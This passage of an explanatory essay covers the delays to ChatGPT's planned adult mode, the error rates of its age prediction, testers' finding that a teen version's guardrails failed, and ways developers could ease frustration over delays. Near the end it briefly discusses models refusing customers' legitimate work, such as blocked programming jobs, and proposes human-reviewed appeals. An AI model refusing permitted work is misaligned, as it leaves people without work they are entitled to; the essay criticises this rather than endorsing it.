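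### ChatGPT's postponed adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would begin allowing "erotica for verified adults" in December, under a principle of treating adults like adults. In December an OpenAI executive moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. On 6 March OpenAI confirmed a second delay without giving a new date, according to QOSHE's *OpenAI’s delayed ‘adult mode’ underscores the challenges of age-gating AI* (2026).

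Many people blamed age checks for the delays to ChatGPT's adult mode, but OpenAI mostly cited other priorities. In December, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving the main product, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout*. In March, a spokesperson said the company was working on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality. The spokesperson added that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. That could include age checks, though the statement doesn't mention them.

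OpenAI introduced age prediction in January. The system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and, if so, restricts sensitive content. If it mistakes an adult for a minor, that person can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company, LexisNexis reported.

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time. If one in ten were under 18 and the system misjudged 5% of each age group, it would treat 4 million minors as adults and 36 million adults as minors. OpenAI could make the system stricter to catch more of the minors, but then more adults would have to send a selfie. A teenager mistaken for an adult loses some protections and, once an adult mode exists, could also be given erotica.

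The company moved faster on restrictions. In August 2026 it launched a version for teenagers and enrolled every under-18 it could detect (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). In October, testers at the non-profit Common Sense Media found that its guardrails weren't working as promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). This is a good reason not to hurry the adult mode, because identifying a teenager correctly achieves little if the version for teenagers is unsafe.

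Nine months after the original date, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the adult content feature still had no launch date and that the old restrictions applied. The delay is easy to defend, but Altman was wrong to name a month before OpenAI had either a working age check or a firm decision to prioritize the feature.

### What might reduce the frustration

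A firm date helps only if the company keeps it. Suppose the remaining tests finish within four weeks half the time and within eight weeks nine times in ten. A company that promises four weeks will be late for half of its launches, while one that promises eight will be late for a tenth. Customers can plan around the later date, and few will object if the model arrives early. If the company can't estimate the time at all, it should say what has to happen before release instead of guessing a month.

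A stated reason for a delay helps when customers can act on it. If a company says other features matter more, people who wanted an adult mode won't welcome the news, but they'll know to stop waiting or look elsewhere. If the company says it needs more time for safety, the explanation is more useful when it also names the unfinished test, because otherwise customers can't distinguish a safety problem from a shortage of chips.

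Developers would prevent much of the anger that followed the early demonstrations of voice and video if they said nothing before access opened. This approach works better for ordinary features than for hacking abilities, which defenders need to hear about in advance. Compensation, such as the usage resets for Astra, helps only the customers who can use it.

Appeals would probably do the most to help people whose legitimate work a model refuses. The selfie check is quick, but it requires a photograph of the customer's face, and 71% of Americans in Pew's survey expected AI to make their personal information less secure. OpenAI could offer another form of proof. For a blocked programming job, OpenAI could have a person review the decision and could save the job so the customer can resume it afterwards. Attackers will appeal too, so the reviewer should rely on evidence of who the customer is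 and who owns the system involved, not on how convincing the request sounds.

Resets and appeals don't help the half of American adults who don't use chatbots, many of whom also think AI is moving too fast. In Gallup's survey, 72% of adults wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to. A developer would give the wider public a better reason to accept a launch by publishing what outside testers found and what it changed as a result.
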